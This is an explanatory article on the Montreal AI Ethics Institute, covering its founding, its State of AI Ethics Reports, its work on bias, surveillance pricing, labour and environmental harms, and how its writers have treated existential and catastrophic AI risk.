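# The Montreal AI Ethics Institute on present-day AI harms and long-term risk

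## What is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and who speaks for it?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a small international non-profit that publishes reports, a newsletter and a website on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded it in 2018. The institute describes its purpose on its *About* page as "democratizing AI ethics literacy", by which it means teaching citizens, policymakers and industry leaders enough about AI to have a say in how it enters their lives.

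The institute grew out of a reading group. Gupta, who had studied computer science at McGill University and went on to work as an engineer at Ericsson and then Microsoft, held public meetups in Montreal throughout 2017. Participants read set texts beforehand, discussed them in small groups and then shared their thoughts with the whole room, according to MAIEI's *In Memoriam* (2024). Butalid was then associate director of McGill's centre for entrepreneurship. In MAIEI's *Open Letter* (2024), he recalled telling Gupta to build an organisation around the community and let the resources follow. Butalid registered its web address in May 2018. Gupta became the public face and principal researcher, while Butalid handled operations, fundraising and partnerships. At the end of his life, Gupta was also director for responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy.

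Gupta died on 30 September 2024, aged 31. Butalid, who had been building a financial technology company, considered closing the institute and then came back to lead it. In a letter of 9 December 2024, he announced that the newsletter would resume the next day. He wanted to turn MAIEI into "a fully functioning institute with paid staff, researchers, and funded projects", he wrote, which implies that it was not yet one. A handful of people run the institute, and in recent years outsiders have written most of what appears under its name.

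### What it publishes

MAIEI publishes a newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, every two weeks. It had more than 15,000 subscribers when Gupta died and more than 20,000 a year later. Issue 202 came out on 27 October 2026. The website carries opinion pieces, essays, summaries of other people's research, a plain-language dictionary and several columns. One column, AI Policy Corner, began in March 2025 as a joint project with the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University. The lab's students write it.

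MAIEI has published eight volumes of its best-known product, the *State of AI Ethics Report* (SAIER). The dates and most of the details below come from MAIEI's index page, *The State of AI Ethics Report*.

| Volume | Date | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | Nine named authors, with Gupta first and Butalid last |
| 2 | October 2020 | Institute's digest of research and news, with pieces by seven guests |
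| 3 | January 2021 | Digest, with a 20-page opening essay by MIT academics and other guest pieces |
| 4 | April 2021 | Digest, with an opening essay by the historian Edward Higgs |
| 5 | July 2021 | Digest, with a new section of views from staff and community |
| 6 | February 2022 | Digest of nearly 300 pages, with chapter introductions by three guests |
| 7 | November 2025 | 48 essays by 58 contributors |
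| 8 | November 2026 | 62 contributions by 91 people |

The series has not been annual, although both MAIEI and the news site AIhub, in *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), call it that. Six volumes appeared in twenty months, then none for three years and nine months. Gupta's death can explain only the last part of that gap.

No SAIER volume came out between one that predates ChatGPT and one published three years after it, so the reports did not record the institute's reaction to the 2023 debate over extinction risk as it happened. That spring, two open letters pushed the possibility of human extinction into ordinary news coverage. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the other placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts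 the surge of complaints that followed from people who thought such talk drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. The institute's newsletter and website are the record for those years.

MAIEI described *The State of AI Ethics Report, Volume 5 (July 2021)* as its own work on the front page, where it also named the team behind the report and gave Gupta as the contact. Volumes 7 and 8, which came after the gap, are collections of short signed essays, mostly by people who work elsewhere.

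### AI ethics and AI safety

The 2023 quarrel was roughly between two communities that study AI's effects on society, AI ethics and AI safety. MAIEI belongs to AI ethics, whose members care mainly about fairness, rights, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. They study present-day harm, meaning damage that existing systems are doing to people or the environment, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, invasions of privacy and the carbon emissions of large models. AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control as systems become more capable. They worry about catastrophic risk, meaning damage on the scale of a whole society or larger, and about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who admits that his sympathies are mostly with AI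 safety, says the two communities differ in emphasis.

People often label the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström thinks the labels no longer fit, and he would drop "long-term" altogether. In 2020, the most thorough forecast of when AI would become capable enough to transform civilisation gave a median of about three decades. By mid-2024, he writes, estimates were often in single-digit years, and calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion. The term survives because nobody has settled on a replacement, and "long-term risk" is best read as a customary name for possible damage from more advanced AI, whenever it might occur. "Near-term" is also a poor fit, since the carbon that a data centre emits today will outlast every model trained there.

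The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is loose. Researchers from both communities now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and often the same behaviour in them. MAIEI's history includes several links between the two. One of the writers for Volume 4 was Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Gupta's best-known research concerned the environmental impact of AI. He was also a member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium convened by NIST, the US standards agency, according to the *Abhishek Gupta* page of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, where he held a fellowship. These links don't make the institute a safety organisation, but they mean readers can't infer its view of existential risk from the word "ethics" in its name.

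### Whose view is it?

MAIEI has taken fewer positions in its own name than the volume of its output suggests. The best evidence of its views is what it has said and done as an institute, and much of that is old. Its *Public Consultations* page lists eight pieces of work, most of them from 2020. They include responses to Canada's Privacy Commissioner, the Scottish government and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and a critique of a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The reply to the European Commission's white paper on AI (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020) represents the institute's views because staff produced it by analysing the Commission's proposals and adding what they had gathered at two public workshops, on 27 May and 3 June.

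None of the eight is testimony to a legislature or a statement on existential risk. The closest is a project with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The project is about what norms should govern the publication of AI research, given the technology's "potential threats".

The institute has also supported texts written by others. It names two, the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI and a call for "red lines" in the European Union's AI law by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. Supporting a call to prohibit some uses of AI is taking a position, whereas membership of a partnership is weaker evidence of the institute's views. MAIEI lists the NIST consortium, Partnership on AI and two industry-linked alliances among its partners, but an organisation can join such a body for access or influence without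 sharing the worries that led to its creation.

MAIEI's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors*, published without a byline on 25 May 2026, is a more recent statement in the institute's own voice. In it, the institute writes that "The risk is ordinariness". It fears that people will hand over decisions to systems so useful and so deeply embedded that they stop noticing the terms of the exchange. This is a worry about power and consent rather than extinction, although someone who feared loss of control over advanced AI could accept most of it. The call is only a plan for a book, however, and it invites writers to treat the framing "as a conversation, not a constraint". The proposed first part, on foundations and governance, had a chapter section called "What Happened to AI Safety?", about safety institutes and responsible-AI teams losing their funding or independence.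 The finished volume instead opens with a part on participation, sovereignty and practice.

Writing that the directors and editors publish under their own names carries the next most weight. MAIEI's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* (2025) lists Butalid as co-founder and director, and Connor Wright, who edited Volumes 7 and 8 with him, as director of partnerships. The team is small, so their views are likely to shape what the institute does. But they do not always write as its representatives, and they sometimes disclaim any broader authority. In his foreword to Volume 7, Butalid says that AI governance is at its core about power, then describes the book as "*a* state of AI ethics, from where we sit, in 2025".

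Kei Baritugo, MAIEI's head of marketing communications, said in the press release for Volume 7 (2025) that humanity's choices now "will determine whether we're doomed or redeemed". The sentences before this are about mass layoffs, deepfakes and disinformation, but quoted alone it sounds like a warning about extinction.

Outside contributors wrote most of the text in the recent reports. Of the 91 people credited in MAIEI's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026), three give the institute as their affiliation. The rest include academics, trade unionists, a teachers' federation, human rights researchers and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Both that volume and its predecessor carry the same disclaimer that the writers speak for themselves and that their opinions need not match MAIEI's "official policy or position". The institute may agree with any given essay, but readers can't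 assume that it does. The disclaimer also applies to the essays by Butalid, Wright and Baritugo, who are all on the contributor list for Volume 8.

Chapter 17 of Volume 7, on AI in government, shows the problem with treating one contributor's view as MAIEI's. Ana Brandusescu of McGill University wants public servants to organise and "collectively slow down AI adoption and implementation". Tariq Khan, who works for a London borough, warns about dependence on suppliers but counts better access for neurodiverse staff among AI's clearest public benefits. Jennifer Laplante of the Nova Scotia government calls the opportunity "immense" and explains how to pursue it carefully. Quoting any one of them after "MAIEI argues that..." would leave out the different views of the other two.

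Editors choose the essays' themes, invite proposals and decide what to print, so the range of topics in a volume is still fairly good evidence of what they consider important. It is much weaker evidence of which side they take on a disputed question, and it depends partly on who offered a piece. In the older digests, the institute's staff reported the findings of research papers, and a clear summary doesn't show that its writer was persuaded.

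The website also takes research summaries, opinion pieces and essays from outsiders. In *Our Editorial Stance on AI Tools in Submissions* (2025), MAIEI says it judges AI-assisted submissions on transparency, originality and intellectual rigour. The criteria don't include agreement with the institute.

Donors' opinions could also pass for MAIEI's if funding influenced what it publishes. *Our Contributions Policy* (2020), which covers donations, gives funders no control over the institute's publications and bars it from accepting money to lobby for specific legislation. The absence of a campaign for or against a particular AI bill is therefore weak evidence of MAIEI's views. The policy also covers the newsletter, the research summaries and the SAIER series, so MAIEI claims full editorial control over reports whose opinions it disclaims. Those positions are compatible, and most magazines work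 the same way. Outsiders have to take the promise about funders partly on trust, because the institute generally names donors of $10,000 or more but lets them stay anonymous if they ask.

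## Which present-day harms has the institute worked on, and why?

MAIEI's work on present-day harms repeatedly addresses bias, surveillance, the treatment of workers and damage to the environment. The institute's two founders did some of this work. Gupta was first author of a 2020 proposal for an environmental certificate for AI, and in November 2026 Butalid testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee about AI and prices. Outside contributors, who express their own views, wrote most of the rest.

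### Bias

An AI system that learns from past records can repeat the inequalities in them. In MAIEI's Volume 7, Adnan Akbar of the company tekniti.ai describes how researchers at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, studied a model for predicting which new students were likely to fail, so that staff could offer them help early. Black students made up 4.2% of the data, and their historical failure rate was 47.7%, compared with 34.3% for White students. A model trained on such records can learn to treat being Black as a sign that a student is likely to fail.

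The researchers first removed ethnicity from the data. The model still did worse for Black students, presumably because it could use details correlated with ethnicity, such as living in a deprived area. They then tried other corrections.

| What the researchers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Removing ethnicity from the data | Lower accuracy for Black students than for White students, and more false alarms |
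| Building a separate model for each group | The least fair results of all |
| Forcing the results to look statistically even between groups | Accuracy for Black students fell below that of the first model |
| Setting a different risk threshold for each group | Accuracy for Black students rose from 61.4% to 64.2%, but false alarms rose sharply overall |

The last method looked best, though it would have given tutors a much longer list of students to help. Akbar thinks this may not matter. In an earlier trial, tutors made supportive phone calls to students identified as at risk, and pass rates went up by 16.5% among White students and 32.1% among Black students. If a false alarm leads only to a friendly call, it does little harm, whereas missing a student who then drops out does a great deal. Akbar therefore wants universities to spend more on tutors and counsellors, and wants data scientists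 to find out what will happen to flagged students before deciding which errors to minimise.

That advice is sensible, and following it would lead to a different conclusion for a police database, where being flagged can itself cause harm. The evidence is weaker than the precise figures make it seem, because Akbar doesn't give the size of the trial or explain whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. About one in every 24 students was Black, so the more striking figure may be based on few people.

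Better accuracy would not solve every problem of this kind. Jess Reia, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, writes in the same volume that facial recognition often misidentifies trans people, which can lead to wrongful arrest or denial of services. Reia also reports that in 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dropped a rule against surveillance based solely on sexual orientation or gender identity. A system that recognised people more reliably would be worse for anyone the state is watching for that reason.

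### Privacy and surveillance

Maria Lungu, another contributor to Volume 7, describes surveillance spreading from airports into traffic lights, classrooms and decisions about social services. Some of it now relies on "data doubles", models of a person built from their past behaviour. An organisation can use such a model to predict what someone will do and act on the prediction, and the person may never find out. Shops could use the same technique to set prices.

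Butalid discussed that possibility on 16 November 2026, when he appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee for its study of AI in algorithmic pricing. MAIEI published his text the next day as an "Opening Statement by MAIEI", so the statement is better evidence of the institute's own position than any essay in the reports.

Algorithmic pricing uses software to set or adjust prices. An airline that raises a fare as a flight fills up is responding to market conditions, and everyone who looks at the same moment can see the same price. Surveillance pricing instead uses information about the customer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee* (2026) defines it as tailoring a price or offer using personal information about an individual or group, potentially by inferring what they are willing or able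 to pay.

Butalid asked for a clear line between the two. He gave the example of a parent who urgently needs baby formula and has few alternatives (Karadeglija, 2026, *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear*). A system that detected the urgency could charge that parent more. Butalid recommended "a general prohibition on surveillance pricing", covering individual prices based on personal information, behavioural data or inferences about the consumer.

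The food researcher Sarah-Louise Ruder, who also contributed to Volume 8, told the same committee how this could become discrimination. If a household buys something often or can't do without it, a seller may infer that the household will pay more. People with coeliac disease or religious food rules have fewer substitutes, and sellers can see this in their purchases. Ruder said researchers had already observed this in the United States. Dino (2026) reported a similar concern from Ontario's human rights commission in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*.

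Canada's privacy law already limits the practice. Companies may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and they need meaningful consent. Butalid's ban would go further, because it would apply even when customers consent, and a parent who needs formula tonight is in no position to refuse. But his recommendation, as Karadeglija quotes it, has no exception for discounts, so it could also stop a shop from offering somebody a lower price based on what they usually buy.

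It is unclear how common surveillance pricing is in Canada, and nobody had shown it to be widespread there when Butalid asked for a ban. Petrarca's *Air Canada, Amazon, Walmart and Ticketmaster Deny Using Surveillance Pricing in Canada* (2026) reports that on 30 November, representatives of the four companies told the committee that they don't adjust prices using individual customers' personal information. Some of them acknowledged using AI and data analysis to inform prices. Noovo Info's *Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon et Walmart nient recourir à la tarification algorithmique* (2026) describes their position in its headline as a denial of all algorithmic pricing, which is the confusion Butalid wanted to prevent. The companies have an obvious interest in denying surveillance pricing, and shoppers can't easily check because each of them sees only one price. The Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic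 pricing and competition* (2025) counted more than 60 companies offering algorithmic pricing services to businesses in Canada.

### Labour

AI can harm workers while companies are building it as well as after employers adopt it. *SECure* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley, 2020) drew attention to the "shadow workforce" that labels the data from which many systems learn. Users of the finished product never see these workers and so have no reason to ask about their pay. The paper proposed scrutinising the whole supply chain and giving buyers something like a fair-trade label.

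Five years later, Blair Attard-Frost of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute looked to unions instead. In an essay for Volume 7, Attard-Frost argues that technical fixes and rules imposed from above can't be relied on to correct unjust AI, because governments are unreliable allies and sometimes do the harm themselves. Workers can set their own terms, as Hollywood's writers and actors did in 2023 when they went on strike and won rules on how studios may use generative AI in scripts and performances. Canadian unions also told Parliament that the country's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would not adequately protect workers from exploitative and unsafe uses of AI.

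The bill died in January 2025. Attard-Frost cites several causes, including the unions' resistance and the government's failure to involve civil society and Indigenous peoples in drafting it. The bill's failure was a mixed victory for workers, because it left them without the stronger protections they had asked for. Canada now depends on procurement and sector-specific rules, as Butalid notes elsewhere in the volume. The Hollywood strikes are better evidence that organising works, though screenwriters had well-established unions and could stop production. Someone who works alone labelling images for a contractor on a short-term basis has much less leverage. Attard-Frost accepts that communities face large differences in power and thinks they will need broad coalitions.

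Volume 7 has less on whether AI is reducing pay or employment. Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, one of its editors, cites a Danish study from May 2025 that found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. AI has become far more capable since then, so the finding is a poor guide to future effects. It also doesn't address complaints about how employers treat the workers they keep. In its call for contributors to the *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)*, the institute asked for essays on closer monitoring, automated discipline, and delivery and taxi platforms that cut workers off with little chance of appeal.

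### Environmental impact

*SECure* is the most fully worked-out remedy among these examples. Its starting point is that training and running large models takes a great deal of electricity, and that the resulting emissions depend partly on how the local grid generates it. The same appetite for computing power keeps out researchers who can't afford the hardware. Gupta, Camylle Lanteigne and Sara Kingsley therefore wanted to deal with environmental and social costs together. Their framework has four parts:

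1. **Compute-efficient machine learning.** Developers use smaller models, or store a model's numbers less precisely, so that it can run on cheaper chips with only a small loss of accuracy. They document the hardware and the performance, and a standard score lets buyers compare systems.
2. **Federated learning.** A model learns on people's own devices, so a company doesn't have to collect all their data in one place. This reduces the damage that a breach can do. It may also cut emissions where the devices run on clean electricity.
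3. **Data sovereignty.** People control what others do with their data and for how long, and can withdraw consent. Communities can set conditions too, such as Indigenous peoples who want their data kept on their own land.
4. **A certificate.** An independent body assesses the product and awards a mark modelled on LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. Consumers and investors can then choose products with less harmful effects.

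The second and third parts posed difficulties. Gupta and colleagues admitted that a large data centre with clean power might use energy more efficiently than thousands of separate devices, and said this still needed testing. Withdrawing data was hard because developers generally had to retrain a model to remove one person's influence from it.

*SECure* gives the most attention to its certificate. A normal certification mark doesn't tell the public how much of a product the assessors examined. That information is in a separate document, the statement of applicability, which can be hard to obtain. *SECure* would put it on the certificate itself. Certificates would expire quickly because AI systems keep changing, and automated checks would make them affordable for small companies. Several certifiers could compete while using the same measurements.

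But the central measurement did not exist yet. The three authors were still experimenting with the formula, and researchers disagreed about whether to count the carbon emitted per unit of electricity or the number of arithmetic operations a model performs. The social side was even less developed. None of the four parts measures how companies treat data labellers, although unfair pay was one of the reasons for the project.

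The plan also relied heavily on consumers. Gupta and colleagues pointed to the success of environmental labels on food, but a shopper can refuse a food product more easily than an employee can refuse software that an employer has bought. Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley describe *SECure* as "in its infancy" on the project's web page. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which makes it easier to find but doesn't show that anyone has certified a product with it.

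Gupta kept working on AI's environmental impact as chair of the standards group at the Green Software Foundation, an industry body. In *What Do We Need to Build More Sustainable AI Systems?*, he warned of "severe environmental and social harm" if developers failed to make AI greener.

By 2026 the institute had shifted its attention from AI models to the data centres that house them. MAIEI asked contributors to Volume 8 about electricity, water, land and planning disputes, and its suggested remedies included litigation, public records requests and objections to permits. The change makes sense because people who live beside a planned data centre can object to it whether or not they use its AI, and without waiting for researchers to agree on a score.

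### How the reports' scope has changed

The State of AI Ethics Reports have continued to cover the four harms since changing from digests to collections of essays. *SECure*, which appeared in the same month as the first report, covered privacy, data labelling and carbon. All three also appear in the 17 chapters of Volume 7 and in Volume 8.

The newer volumes put these harms in a wider political setting. Volume 7 opens with governance and then covers social justice, the use of AI in particular sectors, emerging technologies and collective action. According to AIhub's list of contents, Volume 8 has one part on surveillance, warfare and oversight, and another on labour and infrastructure. The volume also has chapters on AI companions, biometrics, open models and libraries.

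Military AI is the clearest sign of the wider scope. None of Volume 7's five parts has a title about war, but Volume 8 has a chapter called "Military AI takes centre stage". In the call, MAIEI explained that defence money was changing what AI ethics practitioners had to evaluate, and that the same models and cloud services now moved between civilian and military use. Volume 8's contributors include Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, and Shimona Mohan of the UN's disarmament research institute.

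The call had also proposed a chapter on oil, war and the AI economy, with a section on surveillance pricing and algorithmic rents. The final list has no chapter with that title, but Butalid took the issue of surveillance pricing to Parliament six days after the volume came out.

### Why these harms?

MAIEI has worked on present-day harms partly because people can observe them. It told contributors to Volume 8 to anchor each piece in something specific to 2026, such as a court ruling, a deployment or a contract. It did not want essays that could have appeared in 2023 and would read the same in 2029. That requirement is easier to meet when writing about a failed system than when forecasting what AI might do in ten years, so it favours present-day harms whatever the editors think of the alternatives. Some present-day harms are still hard to observe. A shopper who suspects surveillance pricing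 has only a receipt, whereas the Open University researchers had records that let them count their model's errors.

These harms also fall on identifiable people. A student, a data labeller or a town's residents can be asked what went wrong and what would put it right. In his foreword to Volume 7, Butalid complains that governments seldom ask them. When Canada consulted the public on AI in 2025, it allowed 30 days. Civil society groups had to volunteer their time, while companies could send policy staff and lobbyists. He writes that the gap between those who build AI and those who live with it "isn't accidental".

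Butalid stresses power more than any other reason. He and Gupta founded the institute because the people whose lives AI would shape had little part in discussions about it. He also cites a study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI literacy, and calls the result a "democratic deficit", since people can't influence decisions they don't know how to question. When Volume 8 was released, he told AIhub that those affected should have "meaningful authority to challenge those decisions". This explains why the remedies so often involve bans, union contracts and local control, because making a model more accurate would leave the same people in charge.

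### The danger of ordinary delegation

In the Volume 8 call, MAIEI raises a worry about "ordinariness", which extends the argument about power to AI that works well and that people are glad to use. The institute describes a bargain in which people give up effort for convenience, then give up some decisions for faster work or better recommendations. Each exchange can look reasonable by itself, but over time people may lose the ability to understand how an institution reached a decision, and the habit of thinking such decisions through. The institution may also become less accountable, because its judgments now come from a system that nobody can properly question.

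Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher affiliated with MAIEI, describes one way this could happen in Volume 7. Employees and students let AI do some of their thinking and so get worse at spotting its mistakes, which makes them more dependent on it even when it is unreliable. She calls this a "capability-erosion feedback loop" and thinks the same could happen to people's incomes and psychological capacities. She proposes judging AI partly by which human abilities it expands, and buying systems that build skills.

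This is a long-run concern, even though the delegation has already begun. The damage builds up over many decisions, and the worst of it would come later, once the staff who knew how to do the work have left and replacing the system has become too expensive. Butalid makes a similar point about countries that depend on foreign AI companies. He writes that the arrangements they accept now "will harden into defaults", so they should keep the ability to check a system and to stop using it. For public contracts, he recommends independent evaluations and a duty to disclose incidents.

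The harm from ordinary delegation to AI is harder to observe than the other harms in the institute's work. There is no obvious victim to interview, and if MAIEI is right, most people won't notice anything wrong. Ganapini refers to research on declining judgment, but her essay is mainly an argument about where present habits could lead. Testing that argument would require following the same workplaces for years to see whether staff can still do the job without the system and how often they overrule it.

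## How have its reports and writers treated existential and catastrophic risk?

MAIEI does not appear to have issued any formal statement on existential risk. A handful of individuals, mostly outsiders, wrote the pieces it has published on the subject, and they disagree. In 2021 it published a piece about the difficulty of giving AI human values. A 2025 op-ed supported research on existential risk, provided it didn't overshadow present-day harms. In 2026 a columnist who had co-edited one of the institute's reports treated AI companies' warnings about their own products as a sales technique.

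### The early reports

Volume 4, from April 2021, has the clearest early link to AI safety. It included "The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values" by Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that was building openly available language models. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. It is central to AI safety research because a very capable system with the wrong goals could do enormous damage. Leahy later founded an AI safety company, Conjecture, and campaigned publicly about extinction risk.

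The rest of the volume was mostly about other subjects, and its four themes were ethical AI, fairness and justice, humans and technology, and privacy. Alexa Hagerty, the anthropologist from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also wrote for it, but the centre studies pandemics and climate change too, so her affiliation doesn't show that she wrote about extinction. All three joined Gupta that May on a panel about what should come next for AI ethics, according to MAIEI's index of the series. Gupta evidently thought that people who worked on alignment belonged in that conversation, though the panel doesn't show whether he shared their worries.

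The many collaborators on Volume 6, from February 2022, were a similar mixture. They included Robert de Neufville and Andrea Owe, who had both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. But none of the section headings that MAIEI gives for the early volumes mentions existential or long-term risk. Volumes 1 and 3 had sections on security and risk, which could cover ordinary security problems, such as a hacked camera, as well as catastrophes.

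Gupta's own view is hard to establish. He ran the institute throughout the 2023 debate but is not known for any statement on human extinction. He may well have discussed it in the newsletter or at a meetup.

### The 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked in its March 2023 pause letter whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Hundreds of prominent people signed the one-sentence extinction statement two months later.

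MAIEI has made no known formal reply to either text. Its newsletter follows AI news and probably mentioned both, but reporting on a letter is different from taking a position on it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the other researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", an influential critique of large language models, published a rebuttal of the pause letter within days, arguing that it ignored harms already under way. MAIEI apparently endorsed neither the letter nor the rebuttal. Because it is a small organisation that seldom issues statements, its silence is weak evidence of indifference and no evidence of hostility.

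### The safety consortium

MAIEI's website uses the NIST consortium's full name, the "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium", in the sidebar beside columns such as *Tech Futures*. The name makes the consortium look like MAIEI's strongest tie to AI safety. NIST launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Members agreed to contribute expertise to guidelines on testing what models can do, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing risk and marking AI-generated content.

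Much of that programme is useful whatever one thinks about extinction. A watermark on a synthetic image, for instance, helps a newspaper spot a deepfake but does nothing to stop a system that has escaped human control. Meta was also a member, although Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. Membership therefore can't show that MAIEI believed in the threat, but it does suggest that the institute was willing to work under the heading of "AI safety", which some critics of the field would have refused to do.

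In 2025 the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. MAIEI's website still used the consortium's old name in 2026, so the listing may be weak evidence of what the two organisations do together now.

### "Risks vs. Harms"

*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) is the fullest discussion of how present-day harm relates to existential risk that MAIEI is known to have published. Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC, which catalogues incidents and controversies involving AI, and Maki Kanayama, a privacy lawyer, contributes to it. They wrote as outsiders, and MAIEI labelled the piece an op-ed.

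They define risks as "negative impacts that will occur" and harms as damage or loss that has already occurred. They then argue that industry and academia regularly confuse the two, and give four examples:

- A Microsoft classification lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing safeguard has not yet hurt anyone.
- A 2023 paper on society-scale risks by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as harms, alongside lost money and damaged reputations. A breach may cause harm, but it isn't necessarily harmful in itself.
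- A Google DeepMind paper on large language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.
- The International AI Safety Report, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes AIAAIC's own classification of harms as a classification of hazards.

The last example gives the authors a personal stake, though their complaint could still be right. They think such confusion may mislead legislators and encourage companies to neglect the harm their products cause now.

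Pownall and Kanayama offer four causes. First, there are no standard definitions, since laws, industries and academic disciplines each have their own. Second, risks and harms come in many kinds (physical, psychological, environmental, economic), which makes them hard to define universally, and people confuse "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI governance". Third, companies have a reason to avoid the word "harm", because talking about speculative risks lets them discuss safety in public without fixing anything. Fourth, hype favours dramatic stories, so one about superintelligence wiping out humanity gets more attention than one about biased hiring software. They add that some researchers prefer risk because it is mathematically attractive and lets them use control theory and game theory.

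The third cause fits poorly with their own evidence. In the first example, Microsoft used the word "harm" rather than avoiding it, and applied it to something that had not yet hurt anybody. None of the four examples shows a company escaping responsibility, or a legislature passing a bad law, because of word choice.

A more serious problem is that the op-ed defines risks as things that *will* occur, while in ordinary speech a risk is something that *may* happen. The European Union's AI Act and NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which the op-ed cites as an example of varying definitions, both at their core combine the probability of a harmful event with its severity. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people gives an expected loss of 100 lives, which a regulator can weigh against a smaller loss that is certain. Under the op-ed's definition, this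 accident would not count as a risk unless somebody knew that it was coming.

Taken literally, the definition would also exclude most of the debate about extinction, because few people who warn of it think it is certain. The 2023 statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction", which would be pointless if extinction were bound to happen. Pownall and Kanayama probably didn't mean the word literally, because they later write about "speculative risks", which might never happen.

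Restricting "harm" to the past also causes problems. A hiring program that wrongly rejected women last year has done harm, and an employer who keeps using it creates a risk of more. The laws against automated discrimination that the authors want would also reduce a risk, since they would mostly work by preventing future cases. It is still useful to distinguish damage that somebody has documented from damage that somebody predicts, but this doesn't settle which deserves more attention, because a well-supported prediction of something terrible can matter more than a documented nuisance.

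The op-ed ends with four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should separate risks from harms. They should pass laws on current problems such as privacy violations and algorithmic bias, and support long-term research on existential risks "without allowing it to overshadow urgent concerns".
2. Businesses should answer for present-day harms by auditing their systems for bias, making decisions explainable, and dealing with misinformation and job losses.
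3. Journalists should distinguish speculative risks from immediate harms, and public campaigns should teach people how AI already affects their daily lives.
4. Governments should adopt a "dual focus" on present harms and future risks. Independent bodies would monitor harms as they happen, and countries would cooperate on a balance between innovation, safety and ethics.

Pownall and Kanayama don't dismiss existential risk. They want public support for studying it and want governments to prepare for future risks. But in their first recommendation, they call for laws on present-day harms and only research on existential risk. That division makes sense if the danger is decades away, though they call the threats "distant" in the op-ed without arguing that they are. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years would want binding rules for those too, and Pownall and Kanayama don't explain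 why research would be enough.

MAIEI publicised the op-ed, and two days later it put "Risks vs. Harms" in the title of issue 160 of *The AI Ethics Brief*. The issue's summary says that AI decisions in high-impact areas have "long carried risks" and that harms are now unfolding. It uses "risk" in the ordinary sense of something that can turn into a harm, which is a better meaning than the op-ed's.

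### Fear as a sales technique

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia was far less accommodating in June 2026, when he asked in *Tech Futures* why companies would tell the public that their own products are dangerous (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026). He has a closer tie to the institute than Pownall or Kanayama. MAIEI lists him as co-editor of Volume 7, and he co-leads the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network, which produces a column jointly with MAIEI.

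His answer is "fear, uncertainty and doubt", or FUD. Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM and started a rival company, coined the phrase in the 1970s for what IBM's salespeople instilled in customers considering his machines. Kherroubi Garcia's second case is Microsoft, whose operating system MS-DOS competed with a product called DR-DOS. In 1996, DR-DOS's owners alleged that Microsoft had used FUD, deliberate incompatibilities and announcements of software that didn't yet exist to hold back their product. Microsoft eventually settled for an estimated $275 million.

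IBM used the method to cast doubt on a competitor's product, and Kherroubi Garcia thinks that AI companies have adapted it by stressing the danger of their own. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious use. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, warned that it could create serious cybersecurity threats, and set up a consortium to help the security industry prepare. He argues that such announcements persuade people that only the company that built the system understands it well enough to make it safe or advise on regulating it. He concludes that the public should see them as nothing "but a way to manufacture public trust".

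GPT-2 is a good example for him, because a company that says its product is too powerful to sell is also claiming that the product is powerful. OpenAI first withheld the full model, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then the episode had brought the company a lot of publicity.

The historical comparison is less convincing. IBM's tactic worked by scaring customers away from rival products, so that they bought from IBM instead. A company that frightens people about its own product could lose customers and attract regulators. It would benefit only if the fear turned into trust, and Kherroubi Garcia gives no evidence that this happens, nor any example of a government that backed away from regulation because a company had said its model was dangerous.

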